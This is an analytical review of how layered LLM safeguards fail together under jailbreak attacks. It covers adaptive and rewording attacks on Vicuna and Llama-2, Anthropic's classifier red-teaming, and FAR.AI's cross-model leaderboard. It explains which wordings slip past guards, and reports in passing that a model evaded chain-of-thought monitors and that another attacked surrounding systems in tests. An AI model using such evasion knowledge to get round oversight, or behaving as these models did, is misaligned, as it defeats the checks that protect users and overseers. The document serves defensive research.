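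In the corrected experiment, the fifteen pairs that don't include the guard have a behaviour-level φ between 0.488 and 0.646. Ten are below the baseline, and five are above it by at most 0.026. The three estimates of the baseline differ by up to 0.094, so no pair is distinguishable from two runs against the model alone. The six pairs with the guard have a φ between 0.014 and 0.110, but the guard failed so rarely that there was little to correlate.

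A φ near 0.620 is far from zero, so the safeguards' results are correlated. But the experiment can't trace the correlation to anything particular about a pair of safeguards, because every outcome also depends on Vicuna. A filter that blocks nothing produces the same results as no filter, so two such filters should have a φ of about 0.620 however differently they work. Several of the safeguards came close to blocking nothing, as the counts below show.

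Much of the correlation comes from the difficulty of the behaviours, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. The average φ for the fifteen pairs is 0.585. Adjusting for how often the attack succeeded on each behaviour with no safeguard lowers it to 0.171, so difficulty accounts for 71% of the association. A second estimate, from a statistical model with a difficulty level for each behaviour, is 83%.

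The exact percentage shouldn't be taken as a general result. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* used a similar adjustment for language models that judge whether an AI agent's actions are safe. Difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of these models' excess joint failures, depending on which other safeguards the study used to measure difficulty and whether it counted a referral to a human as a catch.

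That study had no adaptive attacker, but it tests whether very different safeguards fail together less often, which Alotaibi and Ahmed could not test. Its safeguards checked 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two of the language-model judges each missed 10.5%, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A set of 174 hand-written text rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

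Refusal-trained models and most guards are both language models, so they are probably more like two judges than like a judge and a set of rules. However, the rules missed 53% of actions from areas they weren't written for. The rules were also less independent of the judges on another team's collection of risky code, where their overlap was clearly positive, though smaller than the overlap among the judges.

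### One guard against two attacks

The guard was the only safeguard that made much difference to the main attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried an attack that reworded the harmful requests, with very different results. The last column of the table shows how many prompts each safeguard blocked in a separate test on 800 prompts from the main attack.

| System | Main attack succeeded | Rewording attack succeeded | Blocked out of 800 |
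|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 74% | 22% | – |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 0 |
| Odd-token filter | 74% | 24% | 7 |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 0 |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 30 |
| Added instruction | 75% | 7% | – |
| Altered copies | 65% | 19% | – |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 786 |

The rewording attack tried a median of 24 prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the main attack, which probably explains why it did worse against every other system. But trying fewer prompts can't explain why it did better against the guard. Of the 300 attempts, 55 got past the guard only with the rewording attack, 6 only with the main attack and 3 with both.

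Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that the guard was still useful against rewording, since 81% of attempts failed. But 78% failed against the model alone, so this figure is little evidence that the guard helped. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacker searched separately against each system and ended up with different prompts. The guard may have blocked many prompts that Vicuna would have answered, and the attacker may then have found others. Even if that happened, the attacker still succeeded almost as often with the guard as without it.

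The added instruction cut the success rate of rewording from 22% to 7%, although it did nothing against the main attack. It makes the model more willing to refuse, so strengthening the model's own refusals worked better against rewording than adding this guard did. An operator who had tested only the main attack would have kept the guard and dropped the instruction.

The likelihood filter is an even more extreme case. It blocked all 100 prompts from an older, non-adaptive attack and none of the 100 from the main attack. A developer who tested one safeguard against the older attack and another against the main attack could get excellent results for both, yet combine them into a stack that either attacker could defeat.

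### The guard and the model on the same 800 prompts

To measure prompt-level overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from one run of the main attack against each of the eight systems in the table, then sent all 800 prompts to every system. They report the results for each safeguard, including the comparison between the refusal training and the guard.

The model alone gave harmful answers to 73.5% of the prompts, or 588. The guard blocked 786 and let 14 through. Harmful answers got out for 1.4% of prompts with the guard in place, which is 11 out of 800. The four possible results are therefore:

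| | Guard blocks | Guard lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model alone gives no harmful answer** | 209 | 3 | 212 |
| **Model alone gives a harmful answer** | 577 | **11** | 588 |
| **Total** | 786 | 14 | 800 |

If the guard's misses had nothing to do with Vicuna's, we would expect $14 \times 0.735 \approx 10$ leaks. There were 11. The correlation is

$$\varphi = \frac{0.01375 - 0.735 \times 0.0175}{\sqrt{0.735 \times 0.265 \times 0.0175 \times 0.9825}} \approx 0.02$$

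The paper gives a φ of 0.071 for the guard on these prompts, but this measures the correlation between harmful answers with the guard and harmful answers without it. The correlation at issue here is between the guard's misses and the model's failures.

This test therefore shows no visible overlap between the two layers, but it could hardly have shown any. With only 14 misses, there could be at most 14 leaks, and even 14 would give a φ of only 0.08. Eleven leaks out of 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 95%, and the range would be wider if it accounted for the 800 prompts covering only 100 behaviours.

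Recall on answered requests is more solid because it is based on larger numbers. The guard blocked 577 of the 588 prompts that the model answered, or 98%, and 209 of the other 212, or 99%. Against this attack, then, nearly three quarters of the guard's blocks prevented a harmful answer rather than catching a prompt that the model would have refused anyway.

The middle probe shows why a low φ isn't enough. It let 770 prompts through, and Vicuna gave harmful answers to 569 of them, close to the 566 expected if the two failed independently. The probe's failures were thus about as independent of Vicuna's as the guard's were, but it stopped only 19 of the 588 harmful answers. Its misses had no particular pattern because it missed almost everything.

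The same probe had blocked 89 of the 100 original requests when there was no attack. The main attack seems to have removed the signal in Vicuna's activations that the probe relied on, while leaving enough in the text for the guard to detect. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm reading often survives jailbreaks, but it apparently didn't here. This result also supports having at least one guard that doesn't depend on the protected model's activations.

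Only 100 of the 800 prompts came from an attacker who was adapting to the guard, and they produced 3 of the 11 leaks. The other 700 came from attacks on the model alone or on other safeguards, so the 98% mostly measures how well the guard handles prompts that nobody had designed to get past it. The separate attack on the guard, which succeeded 3% of the time, is better evidence that the guard still works when an attacker adapts to it in this way.

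Grading errors add some uncertainty. When the automated grader judged the same answer twice, its verdict on harmfulness changed in 4.7% of cases. In the 800-prompt test, it declined to judge 490 of the 6,400 responses from the eight systems, and a second grader labelled 360 of these harmful. One of the paper's authors also labelled 618 responses by hand, most of them chosen because the grader had trouble with them. The author labelled 494 harmful, while the automated graders labelled 402 harmful.

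Errors of this size can't explain a fall from 74% to 3%, or a guard that stops 577 harmful answers, but they matter for the 14 prompts that the guard missed. The graders judged 11 of those answers harmful and three harmless. Three grading errors in either direction would put the number of leaks as low as eight or as high as 14.

### Why reworded requests give a different result

The best guard in Karne's tests flagged only 55% of the indirectly worded requests that Gemma answered, while a guard in the other study flagged 98% of answered requests. The most likely explanation is that the two studies changed different parts of the prompt. This is an inference, because no experiment has run the same guard and model through both tests.

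The main attack appears to have left the harmful request stated outright. The guard blocked 98 of the 100 requests when the attacker simply asked and 96 after the main attack, so it could evidently still detect them. The same attack could get Vicuna to answer. The two layers therefore failed for different reasons, and the guard could catch most of what the model let through.

Indirect wording, by contrast, is likely to make both layers fail on the same prompt, because it removes the plain statement of harm that Karne found they both rely on.

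The rewording attack supports this explanation, because it got past the same guard that had stopped nearly all of the main attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that it changed the requests into ones the guard classified as harmless. This is only indirect evidence about overlap, since they didn't run a prompt-level comparison on the reworded prompts.

Another difference is that Karne's text guards received only the request, whereas this guard could also check the answer. That probably matters little here, because this guard's block rates were the same when it protected a different model. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the guard inspecting the prompt.

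The guard may also have blocked more readily. On 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, it raised refusals from 8 to 26. Karne's thresholds for blocking may have been higher, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Llama Guard 3 still missed most indirect requests at a much lower threshold.

The protected models differ too. Vicuna is small and old, and the main attack succeeded against it on about three quarters of behaviours. Gemma-4-31B is much newer and rarely answers bluntly worded requests. If better refusal training mainly removes failures on openly harmful requests, it removes the failures that a guard is best at catching. The guard could then miss a larger share of the remaining failures, even though there are fewer of them. The 98% may be a better measure of what a guard adds to a weak model than of what it adds to a current one.

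The attack experiments used only one guard, so it is also unclear how much of the result is specific to that guard. In Karne's tests, guards varied greatly in how well they handled indirect requests, and there is no reason to expect them to be equally good at recognising an openly stated request inside an attack.

### Attacking the whole stack

A developer who has tested each safeguard separately can estimate the leak rate of the whole stack by counting the behaviours on which every safeguard failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the results of direct attacks on six assembled stacks.

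| Stack | Estimate from separate tests | Measured | Strongest safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Both text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and added instruction | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Odd-token filter and altered copies | 59% | 66% | 65% |

In all five stacks without the guard, the attacker succeeded more often than predicted from the separate tests. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The stack of six safeguards did better than its best member by about 7 percentage points, but the predicted improvement was 17. The seven-member stack showed no detectable improvement over the guard alone in 300 attempts.

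Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards. This may partly explain the gap for the six-member stack, but it doesn't explain it well for the two text filters, which blocked almost none of these prompts and so had little opportunity to interact. Luck is a better explanation, because the estimate counts an attack only if it succeeds in two separate searches, and each search sometimes fails on a behaviour where another would have succeeded.

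The baseline shows how large this effect is. Two runs against the model alone each succeed on about 74% of behaviours, but both succeed on only about 67%. Someone who treated the two runs as tests of two safeguards would predict a leak rate of 67% for a stack with no added safeguards, when the actual rate is about 74%. This 7-point error is about the same as the gaps for the four pairs, which range from 7 to 9 points.

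So the gaps are weak evidence that combining safeguards makes them less effective, but good evidence against estimating a stack's leak rate from single searches, because a search that fails through bad luck makes the stack look safer than it is. Repeating each search and counting a behaviour as vulnerable if any run succeeds would reduce this error. Attacking the assembled stack avoids it if the attacker is good enough. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that staged attacks have succeeded against whole safeguard pipelines.

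The stacks also refused many harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested them on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts, which resemble its harmful ones, and on 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. A request counts as refused if the model refuses it or a safeguard blocks it, since the user gets no answer either way.

| System | Refused: JailbreakBench lookalikes | Refused: OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
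| Model alone | 8% | 16% |
| Guard | 26% | 35% |
| Added instruction | 39% | 86% |
| Seven safeguards, estimated from separate tests | 60% | 90% |
| Seven safeguards, measured | 83% | 99.5% |

Interactions clearly matter here. Of the 100 lookalikes, the assembled stack refused 23 that no safeguard had refused when tested separately, and this number was the same in all three runs. The safeguards' separately measured refusals overlap, so their estimated combined refusal rate is 60% rather than the 81% that independence would give, but the interactions more than cancel this benefit.

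For an operator who already has the guard, adding the other six safeguards raised refusals on the lookalikes from 26% to 83% without detectably reducing successful attacks. Most of that increase is specific to this unusual stack. The much simpler combination of refusal training and a guard led to 18 additional refusals per 100 prompts here, and those prompts were chosen to be difficult.

### A model that refuses more often

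Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, another 2023 model, but one that refuses far more readily. Without a safeguard, the main attack succeeded on only about 15% of behaviours. The guard lowered this to 1.3%, so it still stopped most of the attacks that would have worked.

The comparison between pairs of safeguards was no longer very informative, because with so few successes a handful of behaviours can change the result. Three estimates of the baseline φ were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. The third run changed the baseline and overturned an apparent confirmation of the Vicuna result from the first two runs, after which the baseline was 0.504 and no pair exceeded it. Difficulty accounted for 34% of the association among the non-guard pairs, compared with 71% on Vicuna.

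The seven-member stack allowed no successful attacks in 300 attempts, but this result is not very impressive because the stack also refused all 500 harmless prompts. Llama-2 alone refused half of the lookalikes and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts. Without the guard, attacks on the assembled stack succeeded on 6.3% of behaviours, compared with the 1.3% predicted from separate tests.

Attacks on Llama-2 succeeded on 50% of behaviours with the altered-copies safeguard and 15% without it, mostly because the attacker found better prompts when searching against the safeguard. On 100 prompts from that search, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 42 without the safeguard and 53 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparing success rates from separate searches can therefore be misleading, even when the attacker is the same.

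On Llama-2, the middle probe mainly blocked prompts that the model would have refused without it. The probe, retrained for this model, blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts (64%), compared with 30 on Vicuna, but the outcomes with the probe were almost identical to those of the model alone (φ = 0.965). In the separate search against the probe, the attacker found no way past it for 48 behaviours, and the attack on the model alone had succeeded on only one of these.

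The odd-token filter blocked 295 of the shared prompts, fewer than the probe, but changed the outcomes much more, with a φ of 0.520. It reads only the text, not Llama-2's activations. Anyone choosing by block rate would have picked the probe, even though the filter stopped more of the prompts that the model would have answered.

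## Red-teaming and deployed systems

The attack experiments used small models from 2023. A company that sells access to a current model can train a classifier to catch one type of danger, then pay people to try to get past both the model's refusals and the classifier. This red-teaming is the most realistic test of the two layers working together, but it usually scores them as a single system, so readers have to work out what each layer contributed.

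### Classifiers trained from written rules

The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues presented in January 2025. The team starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. In the chemical weapons version, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing and using certain restricted chemicals. The harmless list includes everyday chemistry, such as cooking and cleaning products, and also requests that are harmful in other ways, such as counterfeiting money. These classifiers therefore learn to allow requests about counterfeiting, leaving only the model's own refusals to block them.

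A helpful-only model, trained to help but not to refuse, then writes requests and answers on each topic. The team filters out stray refusals, translates and rewords the examples, and combines them with known jailbreaks (prompting techniques that get a model to answer requests it should refuse). Adding the examples from the harmless list improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifiers could then tell dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry instead of blocking both.

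Sharma and colleagues also found that classifiers performed best when they started from a base model and worse when they started from a refusal-trained one. They suspect that refusal training instills a concept of harm that conflicts with the constitution's narrower definition. If so, a classifier that starts from a refusal-trained model may inherit some of the first layer's tendencies. The experiment measured the classifiers' accuracy, but not how often they and the model failed together.

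### Red-teaming the prototype

Sharma and colleagues wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field. Somebody following a long technical procedure needs many correct answers and may not be able to recognise a wrong one, so a single correct answer helps little. The paper illustrates this with a procedure of 50 steps that must all succeed. A full answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and a half-detailed answer gives 50%. If an attacker gets full answers to 60% of the questions and half-detailed answers to the rest, the average chance per step is 0.77. The chance of completing all 50 steps is then about 36,000 times lower than with full answers to every question (the paper's simulation gives about 100,000). This factor is only illustrative, because the calculation treats the steps as independent and an attacker who gets stuck can ask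 again.

HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, helped organise the test. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. Their target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its usual refusal training, plus an input classifier and an output classifier, both fine-tuned from the same model. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), so the paper reports "over 3,000".

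An automated grader compared each answer with what a helpful-only model would give. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half as much detail as that model, and nine answered more than six questions to that standard. Under a stricter standard that required similar detail to the helpful-only model, no report answered more than five.

In exchange, the prototype refused many harmless requests. It turned away about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which no company could accept in a product. The low refusal rate that people often quote for Constitutional Classifiers, alongside the prototype's 3,000 hours of red-teaming, comes from a different system.

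None of the successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks, which leave the harmful aim stated openly. The best reports mostly used harmless-sounding questions, or very long answers that collected marks through volume. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. In Karne's tests and the rewording attack on Vicuna, guards also coped much better with openly stated harm than with softer wording.

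The team traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a software error that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Testing the model and the classifier separately would not have found this leak, because both worked as intended.

### From 14% to 95%

Sharma and colleagues built a second system that a company could afford to run. Its classifiers started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and protected a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. The main test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts, built with techniques the team had kept out of the classifiers' training data.

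The model alone blocked 14% of these attempts, and the guarded system blocked over 95%. The model alone therefore answered 86%, and fewer than 5% succeeded once the classifiers were in place. The share of answered requests that the classifiers stopped is at least

$$\frac{0.86 - 0.05}{0.86} \approx 0.94$$

In numbers, the model alone would have answered about 4,890 of the attempts, and the classifiers stopped at least 4,600 of those. This is recall on answered requests, and it needs no separate count of the classifiers' flags, because every answer that disappeared when the team added the classifiers is one that the model would have given. (The model's responses vary from one try to the next, which adds a little noise.)

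The 94% is strong evidence that the guard was worth having, but weak evidence about how much the two layers overlap. The model answered so many of the attempts that the layers could not have failed together much more often than chance predicts. If 5% of attempts got past both layers and the guard missed nothing else, φ would be only 0.09, and it would be lower if the guard also missed requests that the model refused. As with the guard on Vicuna, the result may not carry over to a model with much stronger refusals.

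An output classifier also has to stop an answer before it becomes harmful. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 full answers to jailbreak attempts. When the team cut off each blocked answer where the output classifier would have stopped it, 117 of the shortened answers were already harmful. Counting those as blocked overstates the system's success rate by about 1.2 percentage points.

The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and needed the 23.7% extra computing already mentioned. People who ask about chemistry are affected more. Of 1,000 real chemistry conversations, the model alone refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the number that went unanswered. On a set of very hard chemistry questions written by experts, the false positive rate was 26%.

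### The comparison that is missing

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who built the next version of the system, compared guards that protected different Claude models. They justify this in a footnote by saying that the 2025 paper shows the whole system's robustness depends mainly on the classifier's robustness. If that were true in general, refusal training would matter little once a good guard is in place.

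The closest evidence in the 2025 paper comes from prompts that people wrote during the red-teaming. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of these on several versions of the system.

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Refusal-trained model | about 14% |
| Refusal-trained model with input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal-trained model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

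Even the helpful-only model gave few useful answers, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards that the answers no longer met the grading criteria.

On these prompts, refusal training lowered the attack success rate by about 2 points, and the two classifiers lowered it by another 13.5. The classifiers stopped 96% of the attacks that worked on the refusal-trained model.

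But the comparison doesn't include a helpful-only model behind the same two classifiers, which would show what refusal training adds to a system that already has them. The published figures only set limits on that addition. Suppose the helpful-only model answers everything that the refusal-trained model answers, plus another 2% of the prompts. Without refusal training, leaks would then range from the current 0.5%, if the classifiers caught all of that extra 2%, to 2.5%, if they caught none of it.

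Refusal training could therefore be almost redundant here, or it could be preventing four out of five leaks. The footnote's claim fits the first possibility, but the data fit both equally well. I lean towards the first, without much confidence, because the leak rate would be about 0.57% if the classifiers missed the extra prompts as rarely as they missed the others.

The prompts also came from people attacking a refusal-trained model. If they had attacked a helpful-only model behind the same classifiers, they would have had to beat only the classifiers, and might have found simpler prompts that worked better. Rerunning the old prompts can't measure that advantage.

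### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions of the system in turn. The first had an input classifier and an output classifier, as in 2025. The second replaced both with one exchange classifier. The third screened everything with a small exchange classifier and sent suspicious conversations to a larger one. The fourth screened with an activation probe instead. For conversations the probe flagged, it combined the probe's score with an exchange classifier's score.

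Participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The table shows compute relative to the first version.

| Guard | Protected model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost | Refused traffic |
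|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

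The fall in cost is certain, but the fall in vulnerabilities is less so because the counts are so small. If the first and final versions were equally robust, a split of vulnerabilities at least as favourable to the final version as 13 to 1 would still occur about 15% of the time, given the number of queries. The three newer versions together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first version's rate, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Even this calculation is rough, because one skilled participant can account for several vulnerabilities.

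Other things also changed between the tests. For the third and fourth versions, the team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions to practise on. The protected model changed as well, and newer Claude models may refuse more or less than older ones. The table therefore compares whole systems, and the footnote about classifier robustness is the only argument for attributing the difference to the classifiers.

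No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours, even when answers needed only half the usual detail to count. In the reward programme, no single attack got fully detailed answers to every question from the third version, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. A reward programme can therefore miss weaknesses that better-equipped attackers can find. The paper reports no comparable expert result for the final version.

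Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of the attacks that had defeated the first version on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly without an attack, and 32% and 49% under the two attacks. Some leaked answers are therefore less useful to an attacker than direct answers would be, although the gap between the two attacks suggests that people could find others that reduce accuracy less.

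On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the final version's probe scores correlated less with an exchange classifier's scores than two exchange classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with an exchange classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two exchange classifiers.

In Karne's tests, by contrast, probes overlapped with Gemma's refusals more than text guards did. The two results can both be true, because Anthropic compared a probe with another guard, while Karne compared probes with the protected model. A probe may add a lot to an external classifier and still miss the requests that the model fails to recognise as harmful. Anthropic measured scores on attack attempts, not recall on requests that Claude answered, so its result doesn't show how much the probe adds to Claude's refusals.

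### Why these guards do better than general-purpose ones

The best general-purpose guard in Karne's tests flagged 55% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, far below the 94% that Sharma and colleagues' figures imply. No experiment has compared both kinds of guard on the same test, but several differences probably contribute to the gap.

Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow field. A general-purpose classifier has to spread its acceptable false positives across everything from fraud to self-harm, while a chemical-weapons classifier can apply a strict threshold to one subject and let the rest through. The 94% figure applies only within that subject, because elsewhere the classifier adds nothing to the model's own refusals.

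The classifiers can also check the answer, whereas the text guards in Karne's tests checked only the request. In the red-teaming sample, adding the output classifier cut successful attacks from 2% to 0.5%, stopping three quarters of those that had got past the input classifier and the model.

Training on attacks is another likely reason. The classifiers learned from examples that the team had disguised in many ways, and performance generally improved as the team added more kinds of disguise. The held-out attempts used different techniques but targeted the same ten questions as the rest of the collection, which the team also used to choose its thresholds, so performance on unfamiliar questions could be lower.

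Finally, the studies define failure differently. Karne required only one compliant response, while Sharma and colleagues required an answer to cover at least a quarter of the topics in a typical helpful-only response, including at least two harmful ones. Their definition excludes vague or partial answers that Karne might have counted. The stricter test makes sense for weapons, where detail matters, but it lowers the leak rate without improving the guard.

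Anthropic's staff designed, ran and graded these tests of their own product. They also published unflattering results, including the 44% refusal rate and the experts' universal jailbreaks, which makes the papers more credible. Outside testers' results have been less reassuring. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and had worked with both developers to reduce the risk. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing with most of the large developers, Davies reports that his team jailbroke every frontier model it tried, though the attacks had become much harder to find.

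### What developers disclose about each layer

Developers tend to say more about which safeguards they use than about what each one stops. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and efforts to detect misuse afterward and act against the people responsible. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had already added classifiers that read the model's activations, and for Astra it put more work into the model itself.

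On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share of requests that the model failed to refuse therefore fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. The post presents these figures as evidence about the model layer and gives no matching figure for the classifiers, so the share that got past both the model and the classifiers may have fallen by much more or much less.

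Suppose a guard misses 50 of 1,000 such requests. GPT-5.6 Sol would answer 410 of the 1,000 and Astra 85. If both models would answer all 50 missed requests, replacing Sol with Astra would leave the number of leaks at 50. If only Sol, the older model, would answer them, leaks would drop from 50 to none. OpenAI could show which case is closer to the truth by publishing how many of the requests that Astra answered its classifiers caught.

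OpenAI seems to have the means to measure the overlap between refusal training and external safeguards. In a different test, of whether agents would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, it ran the safeguards in observation-only mode, where they can raise flags but can't block anything. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Observation mode lets a developer record both what the model does and what the safeguards would have done on the same task. Measuring overlap requires both, but the post reports only the model's behaviour.

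OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom OpenAI has marked as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This could stop many borderline requests, but it makes the model's refusals depend partly on the system that assesses accounts. If that system misses an attacker, the attacker also gets the model's looser refusals, so a single mistake weakens both defences.

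The same overview describes monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to. These tests concern a model's own misbehaviour rather than harmful requests from users, but they suggest that a safeguard that reads what the model writes can, like an activation probe, become less effective when the model changes.

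A developer that offers one model with two sets of safeguards creates a natural experiment. OpenAI restricts Astra's advanced cyber abilities for most users but opens them to testers and, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to approved defenders. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also share one model. Sending identical prompts to both versions would show what the extra safeguards stop, provided that the versions differ only in their external safeguards. If the developer has also changed the refusal behaviour of one version, the comparison can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the external safeguards. OpenAI's posts don't give refusal rates for the two kinds of access side by side.

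### Four systems under the same attacks

An outside tester usually has no access to the layers and can only attack the system as customers receive it. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four current models this way for FAR.AI in July 2026, sending each the same 1,500 attacks through its developer's ordinary interface. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

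The attacks used up to 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half the requests stated a harmful aim fairly openly, and the other half asked for inherently dangerous technical information without stating an aim. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. The cost column gives the estimated price of finding one universal jailbreak by random search.

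| System | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, and none were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences this large don't depend on how the attacks were graded. The automated graders rarely counted a harmless answer as a success, but they missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers found, so the true numbers for Grok and Gemini are probably higher.

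A result of zero is less conclusive, because with no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the true share of universal jailbreaks among such attacks could still be as high as about 0.3%. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. These attacks are the most likely to succeed against the strongest systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, warns that finding no universal jailbreak in this test does not certify a model as secure.

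Testing a whole system can reveal weaknesses that results for a single layer would not show. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology among the expert's attacks fell from 10 to 0, but the number in each of the other areas stayed about the same or rose. An average over all harmful requests could easily have hidden this difference. The test also measures different developers' models on the same scale, whereas most developers compare a new model only with their own previous one.

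The test can't show which layer stopped a request. When a request fails against Claude Fable 5, the model may have refused it, a classifier may have blocked it, or both, and the score is the same in every case. The two strong systems could have excellent refusal training and mediocre classifiers, or the reverse. FAR.AI's summary credits their results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, and the technical report recommends that other developers add independent filters for requests and answers. The advice is sensible, but the test doesn't provide evidence for it, because nobody tested the systems with a layer switched off.

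One finding does suggest that a better guard could have helped the weaker systems. In a separate check, the models could almost always recognise the chemical and explosives requests as harmful, and they refused nearly all of them when no jailbreak was involved. As in Mariaccia and colleagues' tests, the models had the knowledge needed to identify the harm. A classifier that recovered the underlying request, or checked the answer, could probably have stopped many of these jailbreaks.

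GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to having results for both a single layer and the whole system. OpenAI reports that the model refused only 59% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for cyber threats in the deployed system. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI's classifiers caught much of what the model would have answered, but the model's refusals alone could also have produced this result. The two sets of tests used different prompts, and a model that answers 41% of requests on average may not answer 75% of them under any single attack.

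## Open-weight release, where only the trained-in layer remains

OpenAI can run safety classifiers alongside GPT-5.6 Sol because it controls the service that runs the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own machines, with no safety classifier unless somebody installs one.

The refusals come with the download because refusal training changed the weights. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, including to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. The developer can't see this happen or reverse it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, says that the company can't add safeguards or revoke access after release. OpenAI called the document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems around these models.

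### Which layers survive in four settings

The table compares four ways of running the same model. Its last column uses the earlier example in which the model answers 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, the guard misses 200, and 60 requests get past both.

| Setting | Trained-in layer | Guard | Who can fix a weakness | Leaks in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts the model | Intact | The developer's, if it runs one | The developer | 60 |
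| A third party hosts the model | Intact, unless the host changes the model | The host's, if it runs one | The host, for its own customers | 60 with the same guard, 100 with none |
| A user downloads the model and leaves it unchanged | Intact | None, unless the user adds one | The user | 100 |
| A user downloads the model and modifies it | Weakened or gone | None, unless the user adds one | The user, who may have caused it | Up to 1,000 |

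Overlap between the layers is a weakness in a hosted service, but it means that the model loses less protection when it is released without the guard. In the example, removing the guard raises leaks from 60 to 100. If the guard had caught every harmful request that the model answers, removing it would have raised leaks from 0 to 100. A hosted service's safety record is therefore a poor guide to the downloaded model's safety, especially if the service has a good guard.

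People who download a model can also repeat a refused request as often as they like, with no provider there to notice.

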